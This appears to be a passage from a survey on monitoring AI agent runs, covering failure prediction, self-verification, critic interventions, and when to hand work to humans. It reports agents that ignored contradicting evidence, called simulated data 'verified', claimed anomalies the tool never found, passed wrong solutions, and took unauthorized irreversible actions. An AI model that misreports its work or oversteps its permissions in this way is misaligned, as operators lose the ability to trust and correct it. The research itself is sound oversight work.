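A final-answer check can also miss an error when the evidence against it is elsewhere in the run. In 68 (72%) of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For instance, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

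In an example from Badave and colleagues, a user asked whether the water flow in an industrial chiller showed any anomalies in a certain week. The anomaly detection tool returned no output, but the agent that wrote the answer reported that anomalies had been detected. This error is obvious from the tool output but can't be seen in the answer alone.

Agents sometimes work on the wrong task. In 10 of Wang and colleagues' runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the user's task. A check that compares the final answer with the team's version could miss this error, so the check needs the user's original request.

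Wang and colleagues also found runs in which no agent wrote the final answer. They searched the logs of all 58 runs of the Magentic-One system in a public collection of failures. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those the surrounding software still printed a final answer. Checking these answers against a reference answer would reveal that they were wrong, but finding the cause requires the log. The collection's labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 runs.

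An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same mistaken assumption. This result looks worse than it is because the sample contains only failed runs. If a response had fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

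Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. A language model made this estimate from the records, and nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge. The sample also has no successful runs, so we can't tell how many good runs the judge would have stopped.

Agents that check their own finished work do somewhat better when they can still change it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten command-line agents, which nearly always checked their work before finishing. On average, they detected 61% of wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so their checks rescued roughly three in ten wrong solutions. About 93% of their warnings were correct, but only about half of the solutions that passed their checks were right.

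### A pipeline whose own checks found nothing

A check can also fail on every run because of how it was connected. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) studies an early version of a pipeline that looks for errors in company accounts. The pipeline ran 220 times on 120 sets of synthetic invoices, bank statements and similar documents. In 100 of the runs, the documents contained one planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence.

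The pipeline's own checks reported no findings for any document, whether or not it contained a planted error. One component was supposed to compare related documents but never received any to compare, so it always returned "pass". Another treated every document as an invoice. An operator relying on these results would have thought every set of accounts was free of errors.

Boston and colleagues added monitors that examined the pipeline's records from outside. The monitors found about 46 extraction problems per run, which pointed to the component that treated everything as an invoice. But they couldn't distinguish runs with a planted error from runs without one. The pipeline handled every document wrongly in the same way, so one more wrong total made no visible difference.

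The monitors also produced false alarms. Of 10,453 findings, the system classed 243 as critical and sent them for human review. Of those, 220 arose because the simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so its expected count was 20 documents per set instead of the actual 10. The other 23 concerned the pipeline itself.

This was one unfinished system with defects the researchers already knew about, so the numbers don't apply to other pipelines. But an operator of any pipeline could make the mistake of trusting a check because every run has passed it, and guarding against this takes little effort. Before relying on a check, the operator can plant a few known errors, such as a wrong 2024 figure in Harrow's cost table, and see whether the check reports them.

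## When is it better to wait for the final answer?

An early check can save computation and keep an error from spreading, but the run's outcome may still change after the check. An agent that opens last year's Harrow report might notice the mistake two steps later and find the right one. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues measured how well an agent's uncertainty at each point in a run predicts a wrong final answer.

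They tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters. The agents could search Google and read web pages, using at most 80 tool calls. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, with each tool call. The researchers also calculated four measures from token probabilities, including perplexity and entropy.

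At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and it beat the token-probability measures in all 15. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Classifiers that combined the five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62.

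In the main experiments, the agents rated how likely each step was to return useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. That could explain why early ratings predict the answer poorly. However, two other prompts that asked about the final answer gave the same pattern, though they were tested on only one model and two benchmarks.

The table shows how this would affect an operator who flags every run with confidence below a fixed threshold. On average, 62% of runs failed. The last column is a rough estimate based on the published averages.

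| When, and threshold | Failing runs flagged | Flagged runs that fail | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80% | 62% | 68% | About 48% |
| Halfway, below 90% | 96% | 64% | About 88% |
| At the end, below 80% | 46% | 95% | About 4% |
| At the end, below 90% | 76% | 88% | About 17% |

The halfway flags are hardly better than flagging every run, which would be right 62% of the time. Live use would be harder still, because nobody knows which step is halfway until the run ends.

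### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, where an agent gives up on one line of search and tries another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify someone who was a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
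| 2 | Reworded the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning student | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining both clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for a Nobel laureate from Bartels's school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% |

A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one at step 4, just before the search that led to the answer. The low scores were reasonable assessments of searches that the agent later abandoned.

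The researchers counted switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "try a different approach". In a check against 200 hand-labeled runs, this method found 76% of the switches and raised almost no false alarms. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of Humanity's Last Exam runs. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 up to the last switch in every combination of model and benchmark. Five steps later, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

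Hard questions could cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis separately for easy, medium and hard questions. Confidence still became much more predictive after the last switch. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects, so path switching is a plausible explanation that this evidence doesn't prove.

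Other methods may still predict failure early. When another model, GLM-5.1, monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC halfway through the runs was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own stated confidence. At the end of the runs, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. Some of the trained monitors described earlier also detect failures well before the end.

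### Why command-line tasks differ

Early confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Halfway through, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. For GLM-4.7, the AUROC rose only from 0.72 at that point to 0.79 at the end.

Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands have lasting effects. An agent can safely abandon a web search, but a command may delete a file or change a program that later steps depend on, so early mistakes are more likely to persist and changing direction is harder. In line with this, they detected switches in only 50% of TerminalBench runs, with an average of 2.1 per run, compared with 8.5 on BrowseComp. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only whether an agent can undo its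 actions.

### Reflecting during the run or restarting afterwards

The researchers also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ checks the agent's stated confidence at every step and makes the agent reflect and replan when confidence drops below a threshold, here 80%. BrowseConf waits for the final answer and restarts the whole task if confidence in that answer is below a threshold, here 90%. The version of BrowseConf tested allows up to ten attempts and, when it restarts, tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong.

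With two models on all three research benchmarks, BrowseConf was more accurate than AUQ while taking a similar number of steps on average, including reflections and restarts. This supports waiting for the final answer, but it compares only one policy of each kind, and they differ in more than timing. AUQ relies on mid-run confidence, which barely predicted failure on these tasks. BrowseConf also lets the agent start over, while AUQ makes it continue from its earlier work. A mid-run policy might do much better if it used a better signal or restarted the agent instead of having it reflect.

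Restarting also has drawbacks. By the estimates in the table, a 90% threshold would restart about half of all runs, including about one in six of the runs that had the right answer. In those runs, the agent would be told that its correct answer was probably wrong.

All these results use the final-answer definition of failure. An operator who needs every figure to have a source can still decide at the end, but must check the evidence from earlier steps as well as the agent's confidence.

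### Finding the bad step

Judging whether a whole run went wrong is easier than finding where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested both on records of agent runs that averaged 24 steps. The unsafe runs contained mistakes that no attacker had caused, such as an agent stating a hotel's address after the lookup had failed. The table gives F1 scores on the benchmark's 536 synthetic runs.

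| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name one of five types of mistake | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name one of twelve subtypes | 36.7 | 73.2 |

Scores for runs and steps aren't strictly comparable, but people found risky steps almost as well as they judged whole runs, while the models did far worse on the steps. The lowest score, 36.7, overstates the difficulty for an operator who only wants to undo a bad step, because the test also required naming the exact kind of mistake. The best models in this test were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

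The researchers also cut off each unsafe run right after its first risky action and mixed these partial runs with safe ones. The best score for telling them apart was 64.4, and the general-purpose models tended to call partial runs safe. The judges were shown the risky action, so the test measured how well they recognized a mistake rather than predicted one. The later steps in a complete run seem to make the mistake easier to recognize, but by then a mistaken payment, for example, would have gone through.

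### Checking a finished solution before submitting it

Another option is to wait for a complete solution and have the agent check it while it can still make changes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* studied this on TerminalBench 2.1. It replayed each run up to the first complete solution, graded that solution with the official test, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

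As described earlier, the agents missed many wrong solutions and repaired only about half of those they detected. Only about half of the solutions that passed their checks were right, mainly because most first solutions were wrong. For example, if 310 of 1,000 first solutions are right, and the checks pass 90% of the right ones and 39% of the wrong ones, about 280 right solutions and 270 wrong ones pass.

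Even so, agents raised their success rate by an average of 25 percentage points by continuing to work after their first complete solution. Individual agents repaired between 24% and 76% of detected errors, and this share was strongly correlated with their final success rate. Part of that correlation is automatic, since every repaired solution counts as a success.

Training can improve this kind of checking. The researchers let a smaller model write a solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. Training three smaller models on these demonstrations raised their success rates on TerminalBench by 10 to 17 percentage points.

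### When an interruption does more harm than good

An accurate failure predictor can still lower an agent's success rate if acting on its predictions disrupts runs that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

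On HotpotQA, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version. No version improved any of the three models on HotpotQA or GAIA.

The researchers explain this with a simple formula. If a share $p$ of runs would fail without intervention, the intervention rescues a share $r$ of those, and it ruins a share $d$ of the runs that would have succeeded, then

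$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervening helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that would otherwise fail, $r$ is the share of those runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% were, which gives a predicted gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. An operator can run a similar pilot by comparing the same tasks with and without the intervention.

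Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption rather than bad predictions. Qwen3-8B solved 57% of HotpotQA tasks without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. In nearly all the ruined runs, the system interrupted the agent in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the maximum gain from each approach on HotpotQA. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 percentage points, while running every task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11. Neither maximum is realistic, and the second approach requires a full extra run and a perfect way to choose, but the comparison favors waiting.

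Both interventions were crude, but better ones can work. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes HiSentinel, a monitor that gives coding agents feedback during a run. It raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 22 out of 50, rescuing eight runs and ruining one. A competing monitor, SWE-PRM, intervened more often but rescued one run and ruined six. The sample is small, but the result fits the finding that mid-run signals are more useful when actions have lasting effects.

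Intervening selectively also saves computation. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), agents given advice only when a model predicted a problem did nearly as well as agents given advice at every step, and used substantially fewer model calls.

### Intervention advantage

The chance of failure alone can't determine whether to intervene. The operator also needs to know how much the intervention would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues call this the intervention advantage:

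$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $i$ is the intervention, and $U$ is the value of the eventual outcome. If $U$ includes the downsides of intervening, the operator should intervene when the advantage is positive.

For example, suppose an agent has a 30% chance of opening the wrong file and a 30% chance of emailing the wrong person. Asking a person to check either action costs $5 and catches 80% of mistakes. Opening the wrong file wastes $0.10 of computation before the agent notices and opens another. Emailing Harrow's unpublished accounts to the wrong person does $1,000 of damage.

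| Action | Expected loss avoided by checking | Cost of checking | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | 0.3 × 0.8 × $0.10 = $0.02 | $5 | −$4.98 |
| Sending an email | 0.3 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $240 | $5 | $235 |

The risk is the same, but only the email is worth checking. That check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.6%, while checking the file wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certainly the wrong one. This assumes that the agent notices the wrong file. If it didn't notice and used last year's figures in a client report, the mistake could cost far more than $0.10.

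The advantage also depends on whether the intervention can still rescue the run. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. They repeatedly replayed runs to the same point, then compared the outcomes of letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting.

Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%. No threshold on risk can separate these cases if they have the same scores. Better calibration doesn't help either, because it changes the scores without changing their order. For one confidence score, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions.

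The researchers trained one monitor to predict failure and another, with the same inputs and the same kind of model, to predict the value of handing over. The average loss compared with always making the best choice was 0.51 for the first monitor and 0.09 for the second, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, before costs.

A live test on 300 new tasks used a handover to GPT-5.4 as the intervention. A monitor that triggered on predicted failure handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over only 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded. However, with quitting scored as 0 and failure as −1, the controller's average score was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start would have given. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting hopeless runs.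 The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer.

Ordinary logs can't supply the data for such a controller, because they record only what happened after the system's choice. If an agent succeeds after a warning, it might have succeeded without it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) recommends that operators who can't replay runs intervene at random points in some runs and compare the results. The analysis also has to account for later interventions in the same run, since the benefit of one warning may depend on whether others follow.

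### Choosing an intervention

The choice among interventions depends on what is wrong, what each option costs, and whether the operator can undo the agent's next action.

| Intervention | Main cost | What it can and can't undo | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | A few model and tool calls | Leaves outside systems unchanged | Missing information |
| Ask the user | The user's time and attention | Can prevent a wrong action, but not reverse one | A vague request |
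| Restart | Another full run | Discards the agent's work, but not its effects on other systems | Low confidence in a finished answer |
| Human review | Staff time and delay | Can block an action before it runs | An action that nobody can undo |

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each available choice: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task on its own. An unauthorized irreversible action occurred in 3% to 5% of cases, whichever choice came first. The irreversible option wasn't available at every point, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one extra search or question does little to prevent a serious mistake later in the run.

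They then trained a small controller to make these choices for the agent. Its training data covered only a single intervention, after which the agent continued alone, so repeated interventions put the controller in unfamiliar situations. Only one of five rules for limiting its involvement still helped when the researchers reweighted the results by task type. Under that rule, the controller hands the rest of the run back to the agent after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row. The largest gain was a modest 0.058 on the benchmark's overall score.

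A search usually uses the fewest resources of any option, and an unnecessary one does little harm. But research agents already change their searches often without prompting, so forcing a search may add little.

Asking the user helps when only the user knows the missing detail, but agents vary greatly in how well they recognize this. In Matsnev's tests, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of vague shopping requests and GPT-5.1 on 11%. Having the agents rate both kinds of doubt slightly lowered their average task success, from 28.6% with a single confidence rating to 27.0%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring the burden on users, including how often the agent asks, how often users ignore it, and how long they take to resume what they were doing.

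Restarting suits research tasks, where a failed run leaves nothing to clean up. It is dangerous after an agent has issued a refund or sent an email, because the new run may repeat the action. The operator would first have to reverse the action or tell the agent about it.

Human review has the least direct evidence of the four. The handovers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments went to an expert program or a stronger model, and Matsnev's users were simulated. Neither experiment measured how many mistakes a busy reviewer would catch or how long the review would take. The case for human review rests mostly on the size of the possible loss. The Harrow agent can search and calculate without interruption, and a check of the finished answer can trigger a restart. But a person should approve any email containing unpublished accounts before the agent sends it.
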